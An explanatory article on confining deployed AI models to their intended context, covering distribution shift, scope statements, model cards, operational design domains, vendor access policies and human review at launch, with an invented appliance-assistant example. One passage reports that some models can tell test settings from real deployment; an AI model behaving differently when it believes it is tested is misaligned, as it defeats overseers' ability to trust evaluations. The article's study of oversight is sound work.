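# Keeping a deployed AI model to its intended context, and using human review at launch

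## What it means to keep a model to its intended context

An AI model's intended context is the task, users, inputs and setting it was designed and tested for. The developer, the organisation that trains or supplies the model, tests how often it is right on certain tasks and kinds of input, so the evidence that it works covers a limited range of uses. The deployer, which may be the same organisation or a hospital, bank or shop that buys access, then uses the model in a product. Keeping the model to its intended context involves writing down the limits, making sure customers and software stay within them, and having people check the model's work early on, when nobody yet knows how closely the tests resembled real use.

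Traditional safety engineering similarly begins by defining an operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as roads or weather, under which a system should work (Dietterich, 2025, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*). Dietterich observes that machine learning developers usually begin instead by gathering as much data as they can, often data collected for another purpose, and nothing guarantees that it covers the conditions of use.

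### What a test result covers

A model's validated distribution is the mix of inputs it was tested on. Learning theory, the mathematics of how models perform on new cases, offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on inputs that the training data covered poorly.

This can happen without any fault in the model. In an invented example, an appliance maker puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant is right 95% of the time on questions about machines in the current catalogue and 60% of the time on questions about discontinued machines. Questions about discontinued machines make up 5% of the maker's test set. After launch, they make up 30% of real questions, because owners of old machines need more help than anyone assumed.

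| Per 10,000 questions (invented) | Test mix, 95/5 | Real mix, 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, right answers | 9,025 of 9,500 | 6,650 of 7,000 |
| Type B, right answers | 300 of 500 | 1,800 of 3,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.25% | 84.5% |

The assistant's error rate more than doubled, from 6.75% to 15.5%, even though the model hadn't changed. The entire increase came from 25% of the traffic moving to a type on which the assistant is 35 percentage points less accurate (0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875). A maker that kept only the overall figure could not have predicted this. With separate figures for A and B, it could have calculated the accuracy for any mix of the two, but it would still know nothing about the accuracy on a type C that the test left out.

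### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between testing and use, either in the inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. The appliance maker faced covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. If x is the input and y the right answer, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Hardware can cause the same kind of shift, as when a camera starts to blur, and so can a move to another place. Their example of such a move is a car built for American roads and imported to Britain.

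In a concept shift, the same input comes to have a different right answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large models that many products are built on, defines it as a change in p(y|x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal displeasure becoming slang for approval. A model that sorts reviews by sentiment then starts to read praise as criticism. In the invented example, suppose the maker extends its warranty from two years to three, for machines already sold as well as new ones. A customer who asks whether a 30-month-old washing machine is still under warranty types the same words as before, but the right answer has changed from no to yes.

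The task can change too. Hodge and colleagues compare a cleaning robot and a delivery robot that work in the same hospital but face different situations because their jobs differ. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats this as a shift at the level of tasks instead of samples. The appliance maker would cause such a shift if its staff began using the assistant to decide which refund claims to pay. The assistant's answers about the warranty might be as accurate as before, but nobody has tested its decisions on claims.

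Each kind of shift has to be detected differently. A deployer can find a change in the mix by comparing incoming questions with the test set, without knowing the right answers. A change in the relation does not show in the inputs, so someone has to supply fresh right answers or report that the warranty has changed. A change of task may be visible only in what people do with the outputs. The repairs also differ. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that a concept shift may require the model to relearn the task, for instance through further training on new examples.

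The first two kinds of shift are harder to separate than the notation suggests. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a shift in the relation is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap. If the appliance maker's test contained no questions about gas ovens, the maker has no earlier relation between such questions and their answers to compare with the present one. Without that measurement, it gains little by arguing over which kind of shift it faces.

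### Out-of-scope requests and out-of-distribution inputs

Out-of-scope requests are easy to confuse with out-of-distribution inputs. A request is out of scope if it asks for a task the system is not meant to do, whether or not the model could do it. For example, writing a Python program is out of scope for the appliance assistant, even though the program might well be correct. An input is out of distribution if it is unlike anything in the training or test data, even if the task is the intended one. For example, the assistant is meant to answer questions about dryers, but it may do very badly on one about a dryer from 1988 that comes with a photograph of its corroded label.

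The deployer decides what is out of scope, but whether an input is out of distribution depends on the training data. The assistant should decline the Python request, but it should pass the dryer question to a person because the customer is entitled to an answer. Hodge and colleagues make the same distinction with traffic signs. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the intended domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but thinly covered by the training data. They add a third case, in which the data cover a sign adequately but the model has still failed to learn it. Neither a scope rule nor a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be relied on to find that error, so it has to be caught through testing and human review.

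In the research literature, the abbreviation OOD usually stands for "out-of-distribution". *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether language models keep to an assigned purpose, instead uses it for "out-of-domain" queries, meaning requests that are out of scope.

### Why general-purpose models need limits from outside

The design of a traffic-sign detector helps keep it to its task because it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a poem, whereas a large language model will attempt nearly anything a user types. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. They describe its capabilities as "jagged" because a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one, so success at one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. Dietterich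 finds no defined operational design domain for general-purpose AI except in narrow applications, so whoever builds the application has to define one.

Lei and colleagues describe a general-purpose model as operating within broad safety policies, and the policy for a particular assistant as permitting a narrower set of questions within those limits. Deployers commonly write the assistant's policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages.

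Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes a similar division of labour. Businesses that build on Claude may prevent it from producing content unrelated to their core use case, and they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms by accepting Anthropic's usage policies. But when a business's instructions don't cover a request, Claude should help by default. If the system prompt concerns customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically answer, because the business would probably want it to.

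Lei and colleagues are stricter, arguing that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". They say they believe such a lapse is a sign that more important rules may fail too, but their benchmark only counts acceptances and refusals and does not test this. Their position conflicts with Anthropic's less than it appears to, because the agents in *OffTopicEval* had explicit lists of forbidden behaviour, while Anthropic's default applies where the instructions don't cover a request. A deployer's prompt that only describes the intended task may therefore not exclude other tasks.

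Keeping a model to its intended context is different from blocking malicious use. The visitor's request for a Python program is off-topic but harmless, whereas a fraudster can misuse a marketing assistant without leaving its task, by asking for a persuasive email. Some tools serve both aims, including the guardrail, a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a filter trained to detect off-topic prompts. The paper also reports tests on collections of misuse prompts, on the grounds that such requests are effectively off-topic for an assistant with a narrow domain. That reasoning applies to a request to build a weapon but not to the fraudster's email, so a deployer that restricts scope still needs defences against misuse.

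### How much harm comes from shift

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut argues that many safety failures after release result from distribution shift. Developers presumably saw no serious misbehaviour in training, or they would not have released the system, so if it misbehaves in use, something about use probably differs from training. He cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which neural networks that had learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the first. He also cites the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian outside a normal crosswalk contributed to a collision.

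Plaut admits several exceptions. Developers may have missed a fault before launch because it was rare or their tests were inadequate, or they may have seen it and judged it acceptable. Several agents may each behave safely but cause harm together. Privacy problems have largely separate causes. The first exception deserves particular weight, because a fault that affects one question in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 questions. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day will produce that fault about once a day, even without any shift.

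The argument is also hard to refute, which is a weakness. No two days of use are identical, so someone can describe almost any failure as a shift after the fact. That description is hard to check because most language models' training data are not public, as Plaut notes. He claims only that shift is a useful way to think about failures. A deployer can use a narrower notion of shift, because it has its own test set and can compare real inputs with it.

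Better training would reduce the problem but not remove it. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data give it no way to tell whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training, but they cannot add everything, and new kinds of situations will keep arising after training ends.

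### People in the loop, and why at launch

Plaut thinks constant human supervision does not solve this either. As AI systems multiply, there are too few people to supervise them, and people may be too slow to approve each action in time. A second AI system acting as supervisor can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Plaut would rather train systems to recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help. A deployer can also vary the amount of supervision over time, with most of it at the start of deployment.

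A deployer can choose from three main arrangements. In a silent run, also called shadow mode or a silent trial, the system works on live inputs, but its outputs are only logged and affect nobody. The invented assistant would draft answers that no customer sees. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each output before it takes effect, so an employee would approve each of the assistant's answers before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, and a person watches, samples or intervenes. The assistant would send answers itself, and an employee would read a sample the same afternoon. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use much the same definitions for hospitals. They caution that the arrangements are not necessarily successive steps, and that a human in the loop may remain the right choice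 permanently for many applications.

Some systems with a "human in the loop" provide less human review than the phrase suggests. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe people whose job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made, which gives an automated process the appearance of oversight. They use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures, and they associate "oversight" mainly with detecting and repairing failures later. By these definitions, an employee who reads each draft and has the time and authority to reject it exercises control, while one who samples sent messages mostly exercises oversight, since a wrong answer has already reached the customer. Even a reviewer with full authority may accept automated suggestions without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

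The reason to concentrate human review at launch is that the deployer knows least about the real inputs then. A test set reflects a guess about who will ask what. The appliance maker guessed that 5% of questions would be about discontinued machines, but the true share was 30%, which a few weeks of logs would have been enough to measure. Tests can also mislead when the questions are well chosen, because some models can distinguish test settings from real deployment, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Some checking has to continue after the launch period, though. If the warranty changes a year after launch, reviewers who left after the first month will not see the wrong answers that result.

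A deployer first writes down the intended context in terms that a test can check, and binds customers and users to it through access rules, terms of use and law. It then adds technical measures that make a language model decline other tasks and hand unfamiliar inputs to a person. Next, it does a silent run, and then has human reviewers check outputs that reach people. The deployer has to measure how many errors the reviewers catch before it can decide whether to widen the context or withdraw the reviewers. For as long as the system runs, the deployer has to be able to recognise when the system has left its context, and respond.

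## Writing down the intended context so that it can be tested

A scope statement replaces a general purpose, such as "Help customers with their appliances", with limits that a test can check. Given only that purpose, two testers could reasonably disagree about whether the support assistant may suggest a recipe. The scope statement names the task, the users, the permitted inputs, the excluded cases, the setting in which the system runs and the role that people must play. Beside each limit, the author records the test evidence for it or notes that none exists.

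Most of these entries have precedents in the model card, which developers publish with a model, and the operational design domain (ODD), which engineers write for automated vehicles.

### Intended use in model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model. Its "intended use" section has three entries. The first gives the task, which the developer can define broadly or narrowly. For example, a plant recogniser might cover the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. The second names the intended users, such as hobbyists or businesses. The third, "out-of-scope uses", covers uses that a reader might easily assume the model can handle, much like the warning label on a toy. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of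 one).

A program can enforce that sample entry by counting. Other entries are harder to check. The paper includes a card for a classifier of toxic comments that is "not intended for fully automated moderation". The classifier's output looks the same whether or not a moderator reads it, so to check this limit, someone has to look at how the deployer uses the classifier.

In a separate section of the card, the developer lists the factors it can foresee changing performance, such as the people concerned, the camera or the lighting, then lists those it tested and explains any difference. The paper's card for a smile detector lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but the evaluation covers only gender and age because the public dataset had no labels for the rest. Someone writing a scope statement can compare the two lists to see which limits were measured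 and which were assumed.

### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A later standard, ISO 34503, specifies how to describe such a domain for road vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes the usual definition, in which the operating conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

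*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD as having two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, such as a car's speed. The ontology records how the parameters depend on one another, such as how a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Ranges alone would allow the combination of a top speed and a sharp bend that are each acceptable but impossible together.

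The concept has spread beyond cars. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies a similar definition to any AI-based system. A German specification for railways, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, followed in 2025. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train builder Alstom say that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They think all AI applications would benefit from ODDs.

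A clear example is a factory model that inspects photographs of welds for defects. Experts set limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (between −30° and +30°) and how far the piece may be displaced in the picture (up to 5 millimetres). A tester can photograph a weld at 29° and at 31° and check that the system accepts the first and rejects the second. But these limits only cover how the photograph is taken, so a photograph of an unfamiliar type of weld could satisfy all three and the model might still miss a defect.

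This problem is worse for text. A deployer can measure a message's length and detect its language, but neither predicts well whether the assistant will answer correctly. The topic matters far more, but it can't be measured as a number. So the deployer has to name categories, such as "error codes on current dishwashers", and someone has to judge which category each message belongs to.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts the ODD to general-purpose models. It replaces categories such as roads and weather with the application, the people involved, the component or interface through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or language, and the assets at stake. A model that serves many applications needs a separate risk assessment for each. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft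 design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

Khlaaf also wants the statement to specify what a "human in the loop" is there to do, because the person might be correcting errors, carrying accountability or deliberately slowing the process down. "An employee reviews the answers" could mean any of these, whereas a tester can check whether "an employee corrects wrong part numbers before the answer goes out".

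*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, includes authorisation rules and social restrictions in the ODD alongside physical conditions. Its example is a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but that the hospital forbids from entering at certain hours. Most of the important limits on a support assistant also concern what it is permitted to do.

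### How fine the categories should be

Wiesbrock argues that test cases must cover the whole domain and occur in realistic proportions, because overall accuracy depends on the mix, as it did for the invented appliance maker. In his example, two testers who choose opposite mixes of cats and dogs measure the same image classifier at 94% and 86% accuracy. A scope statement should therefore name each category and give its expected share, so that staff can compare those shares with the first logs.

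Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each category. He concedes that hardly anyone has the capacity to do this systematically, and recommends going as far as is practical.

Suppose the appliance maker's test set held 4,000 questions, 200 of them about discontinued machines, and the assistant answered 120 of those 200 (60%) correctly. If the maker had divided those 200 further, it might have found that the assistant correctly answered 114 of the 150 questions about machines with a digital manual (76%), but only 6 of the 50 about machines without one (12%). The 60% average would then describe neither group accurately. A limit based on whether a machine has a digital manual would be much more useful than one based on whether it is still in the catalogue, because the assistant does tolerably well on discontinued machines with a manual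 and fails almost completely on those without one.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts normally write an ODD early in development. Christensen and colleagues propose a way to derive one afterwards from data recorded during operation, for cases where nobody can specify in advance how the conditions interact.

Each recorded condition is a point in a space whose dimensions are parameters such as altitude and speed. The method surrounds every point with a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines these local scores into an overall score, called the affinity:

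α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points give a new condition local scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give 0, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer chooses what share of genuine operating conditions the method may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and calibrates on records held back for that purpose. If the engineer also has examples of conditions outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby functions until each example scores below a set maximum.

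The researchers tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs they knew. The component for vertical manoeuvres supplied 622,110 recorded states, and the one for horizontal manoeuvres 385,925. Over 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there, whereas accepting every point would have been correct for only 79% and 74% of them respectively. But at the calibrated threshold, the method identified only 59% of the points that belonged to the vertical domain and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of either.

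The method did far better than a simple boundary around all the data. In a region that the researchers had cut out of the vertical domain, the simple boundary wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the region.

Christensen and colleagues state that their method finds where operational data are dense, not where operation is safe. The ODD would therefore include a dangerous condition that pilots often met and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. They have not tested what happens if conditions change between development and use. They intend the method to support expert judgement, and a monitor could also use the affinity during operation. The method would be difficult to apply to a support assistant because it needs numerical parameters with meaningful distances between values, and customers' questions don't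 come with these.

### The appliance maker's statement

The invented appliance maker builds its assistant on a general language model and expects 2,000 requests a day. Its scope statement begins with the conditions that apply to every task:

- **Users:** private customers who own one of the maker's machines or are thinking of buying one.
- **Inputs:** typed messages in English. A message with a photograph goes to a person.
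- **Setting:** the maker's website, under the warranty terms in force at launch. The assistant can read the manuals and the parts database but cannot change an order or pay out money.
- **Human role:** employees answer whatever the assistant hands over, and they correct its errors during the launch period.

The tasks follow, each with its test.

| Line of the statement (invented) | Test |
|---|---|
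| Allowed: explain how to use a machine and what its error codes mean | A technician marks answers to past customers' questions against the manual, with separate scores for current and discontinued machines |
| Allowed: say whether a machine is under the two-year warranty | Purchase dates 23 and 25 months back, and messages without a date, where the assistant should ask for one |
| Allowed: name the spare part that fits | A script compares the answer with the parts database for every model |
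| Forbidden: decide a refund or warranty claim | Messages that ask for a decision outright, and others that lead up to one. Any promise of money is a failure |
| Forbidden: explain a repair that requires opening the casing | Pairs of similar requests, such as cleaning a filter (allowed) and replacing a heating element (forbidden) |
| Forbidden: do anything unrelated to the maker's machines | Requests for Python programs, homework and travel plans, which the assistant should decline |
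| Unclear: how long to roast a chicken in one of the maker's ovens. Rule: answer only from the cooking table in the manual | Dishes that are in the table and dishes that are missing from it |
| Unclear: whether to finish a load when the dryer smells of burning. Rule: tell the customer to switch the machine off, then hand over to a person | Many wordings of the same danger, including some that mention it only in passing |

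The pairs of similar requests, one allowed and one forbidden, matter because an assistant that refused everything would pass every test that used a forbidden request. Its false refusals would show up only in the tests that used allowed requests.

The maker needs to decide how to treat the unclear cases before anyone can test the model. A quick preliminary check is to have three employees separately sort 50 borderline messages using the written rule. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague for a model's score against it to mean much.

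The maker should also decide in advance how much testing each line needs. Wiesbrock treats tests as independent draws that each pass or fail, so the maker can calculate how many to run. Say the maker will tolerate failure on at most 1% of requests that ask the model to decide a claim. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 tests without a failure would support the limit with 95% confidence, and a single failure would mean the maker needs more tests. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, so 299 polite questions would be poor evidence of how the model handles a customer who argues for twenty messages.

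The evidence on discontinued machines is thin. By the same arithmetic, with 120 right answers out of 200, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 53% and 67%. At the expected 5% share, the assistant would get 100 such questions a day and answer about 40 of them wrongly. At the real share of 30%, it gets 600 and answers about 240 wrongly.

An assistant that meets every line of its specification can still be unsafe. Khlaaf objects to developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intended, because what they intended can itself cause harm. For example, if a manual recommends a dangerous way to descale a boiler, an assistant that repeats it accurately is within scope. The maker needs to assess separately what could go wrong when the assistant works as specified.

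### A card that did not restrain use

OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a January 2021 image model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, sets unusually strict limits. It puts any deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. OpenAI's reason is that CLIP's performance varies a good deal with the set of labels it chooses between, so each application needs its own tests. The card also limits use to English, because OpenAI had not purposefully trained or evaluated the model in any other language. Further testing could justify lifting these limits, but surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope however well the model performs. Separating these two kinds of limit in a scope statement makes it less likely that someone will treat a good test result as permission for a use the deployer had excluded on principle.

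Later in 2021, the makers of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, filtered it with CLIP. CLIP gave each pair of image and caption a similarity score, and the makers dropped all pairs below 0.3, which left about 414 million (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, *Multimodal datasets*, 2021).

To see what such a cut-off could do, the three researchers gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, so the filter would have dropped it. The caption describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have stayed. Two hand-picked captions don't show how often this happened in the dataset, but they illustrate the kind of untested behaviour described in the card's warning.

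It is less clear whether the filtering broke the card's terms. Birhane and colleagues write only that "one might argue" that CLIP was not intended for this. Sorting training data is not obviously a deployment, and the card only advises against non-deployed uses that have not been thoroughly tested. Clearer wording might have changed nothing, since anyone could download the model without proving that they had read the card. A copy of CLIP's page from August 2026 shows 6.4 million downloads in the previous month. Automated systems may account for many of these, but the rest are unlikely to have all gone to researchers studying the model's weaknesses, which was its main intended use.

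### What cards leave out

Many cards do not state limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in the section on training in 74.3% of the cards and the section on limitations in 17.4%. Of the sections on uses, only 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses.

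That was before the current generation of models, and popular models now rarely lack a card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models with public trained parameters, as of January 2026. All but two had a card. Three quarters had at least one safety-specific field, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, the developer's list of prohibited uses.

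They mainly complain that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw or under what conditions. A deployer can't turn such a warning into a test. Chae and colleagues also found no meaningful relation, within the 500, between a model's popularity and how much its card covered safety and governance, so demand from users does not seem to be improving the cards. However, they measured coverage by counting keywords, and a card can include those keywords without giving useful limits.

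### What documentation still achieves

Mitchell and colleagues expected part of this, and wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it and that other checks, such as third-party audits, should accompany it.

A good card helps readers use a model properly. The paper's card for the toxicity classifier compares the first version with the fifth and shows that the first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users had discovered this after release. If the developers had reported separate results for such terms at launch, they might have found the fault earlier, and a website could have decided not to rely on the classifier for those comments.

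Some evidence suggests that people respond to model cards. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and compared them with 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose moderately. The experiment did not measure whether people became more likely to use the models in their intended context.

A deployer's own scope statement is more likely to affect what happens, because the same organisation can build the product around it. Lawyers can draw the terms of use from it, and in Europe its contents overlap with what the law calls a system's "intended purpose". Engineers can turn its lines into refusal rules and tests, and update them when something changes. If the appliance maker extends its warranty from two years to three, its staff can correct that line and rerun the test with purchases made 35 and 37 months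 ago. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that in safety-critical work, retraining a model to cope with changed inputs also means revising the operational design domain (ODD), which they describe as slow and expensive.

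## Binding customers and users: access, terms of use and law

A scope statement binds nobody outside the organisation that wrote it. To make customers follow it, a developer can choose who gets access, set conditions on use and end access for customers who breach them. The law adds duties that a contract cannot waive. OpenAI has tried most of these methods since 2020 and has brought back some that it had dropped, in a narrower form.

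### OpenAI's review of applications

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive a reply. Customers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed every application they built before it went live. OpenAI (2020) listed the questions its reviewers asked:

- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
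- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the applicant plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

OpenAI singled out open-ended applications, in which users could easily produce large amounts of text from any prompt they liked, as especially likely to be misused. Deployers could make an application safer by constraining it. OpenAI's examples were a human in the loop, restrictions on who could use the application, filtering or other processing of outputs, limits on input and output length, active monitoring, and limits on topic.

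The invented appliance assistant would have done well on this test because it answers only questions about the maker's machines and passes difficult questions to employees. The maker could have strengthened its case by capping messages at 1,000 characters. A website that turned any instruction into an essay would have done badly, even if it ran on the same model.

Applicants also had to show how the application behaved outside its task, by sending OpenAI a video of each feature, at most two minutes long, with several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. They stated the length limits, described the users and explained the application's safeguards. OpenAI typically replied within two business days. According to Packt's *Going live*, a guide for GPT-3 developers, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, even inside one company. Anyone who launched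 without approval could lose access immediately and permanently.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. OpenAI said in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that it still reviewed all of them and required safety measures such as user verification, human review or rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send.

### How the review ended

OpenAI removed these barriers one at a time, starting with the waiting list for access on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) said progress on safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It still reviewed applications before they launched. As late as June 2022, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with the developers Cohere and AI21 Labs, listed approval of applications among the ways to enforce usage rules.

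OpenAI ended case-by-case review on 25 October 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Deployers could then launch without waiting for approval if they complied with the policies, but they still had to submit a form with a short video and confirm that they were sending OpenAI an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, OpenAI also stopped requiring registration. The end of review drew wider attention only on 1 March 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman posted that OpenAI had removed its pre-launch review (Gizmodo, 2023).

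OpenAI's main reason for dropping its pre-launch review was that it could now watch what customers did after launch. In its November notice, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company predicted that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce friction for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* also credits better automated monitoring. The company also argued that the "overwhelming majority" of applications had passed the review, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*.

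A high pass rate is weak evidence that the review had little effect. Applicants knew what OpenAI would ask, so they may have added safeguards in order to pass, and people with unacceptable plans may never have applied. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for misuse before and after the change.

Deployers could launch sooner but were less certain that their applications would be allowed. In another forum thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled long delays under the old system. Another worried about spending months on an application and finding out after launch that they had misunderstood the rules.

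### Human review as a condition of use

OpenAI and Anthropic now let most customers launch without asking permission, but they require human review where an error could seriously harm someone. OpenAI's policies, effective 20 November 2026, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and essential government services. A July 2026 copy archived by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks policy changes, covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new text also mentions transactions and submissions. This matters for AI agents because filing a form can affect someone's rights even if nobody would call it a decision.

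OpenAI does not specify what the reviewer must know or do, except that a licensed professional must be appropriately involved when a tool gives tailored advice in a licensed profession. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers recommendations in eleven areas much like OpenAI's, is more exact. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone acts on it or gives it to an individual as advice. That person must have the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must be told that AI was involved.

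For machines that can injure people, such as a robot arm or a vehicle, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the machine and stop it at any time. A controller independent of the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. The controller's limits are easier to verify than meaningful human review, because an inspector can command the machine to exceed a limit and see whether it does.

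Anthropic exempts general information from human review, along with the application of a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the individual. The invented assistant's check of whether a machine is under two years old would therefore need no reviewer. Where the law permits, a customer may also act without review on certain decisions that wholly favour the person. Suppose the appliance maker also sold breakdown insurance and let a model decide the claims. It could pay a claim in full automatically, but a qualified person would have to review a refusal or a partial payment. This exception concentrates reviewers' time on the errors that hurt customers, but leaves overpayments unchecked.

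In 2025, Anthropic applied these requirements only where consumers saw the model's output, and exempted dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses its products to make such a recommendation. ConductAtlas gives their effective date as 12 November 2026.

Both companies enforce their policies mainly by monitoring use. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit its service, or suspend or end its access. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose other penalties, and customers can appeal. But monitoring is poorly suited to this rule. If a bank uses a model to assess a loan application, the request looks the same whether a loan officer studies the answer or software rejects the applicant at once. The developer would have to ask the bank for records, or learn of the breach from an employee or a rejected applicant.

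### Access for registered and vetted users

Microsoft kept a form of advance approval for some of its cloud services. Its Limited Access list includes speaker recognition, face identification, custom synthetic voices and permission to modify the content filters or abuse monitoring on OpenAI models. A customer must work directly with a Microsoft account team and choose its use case from those on a registration form. It can't describe a new use and proceed. Microsoft usually replies within five to ten business days, and approval covers only the registered use.

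Microsoft may ask customers to verify their information again. This can catch a customer that admits to a new use, but the form alone would not reveal a false statement. When Microsoft introduced the scheme, existing customers without an approved registration were to lose access after 30 June 2023. Some limits depend on the user rather than the task. For example, Microsoft prohibits any use of its face recognition by or for US police departments.

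In 2026, developers began to vary a model's refusals according to who was asking. A request to find an exploitable flaw in a program reads the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or someone planning to break in, so filtering the text better can't fully separate them. Refusing everyone also blocks defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates.

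Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, alongside Claude Mythos 5. Their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were openly two versions of one model. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5.1 with the standard protections, while Mythos 5.1 had more permissive safeguards for approved cybersecurity and life-science work. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations in its trusted-access programmes.

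OpenAI grades access more finely. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding vetted access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommends starting with Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive security work. Daybreak Red is more permissive.

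| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

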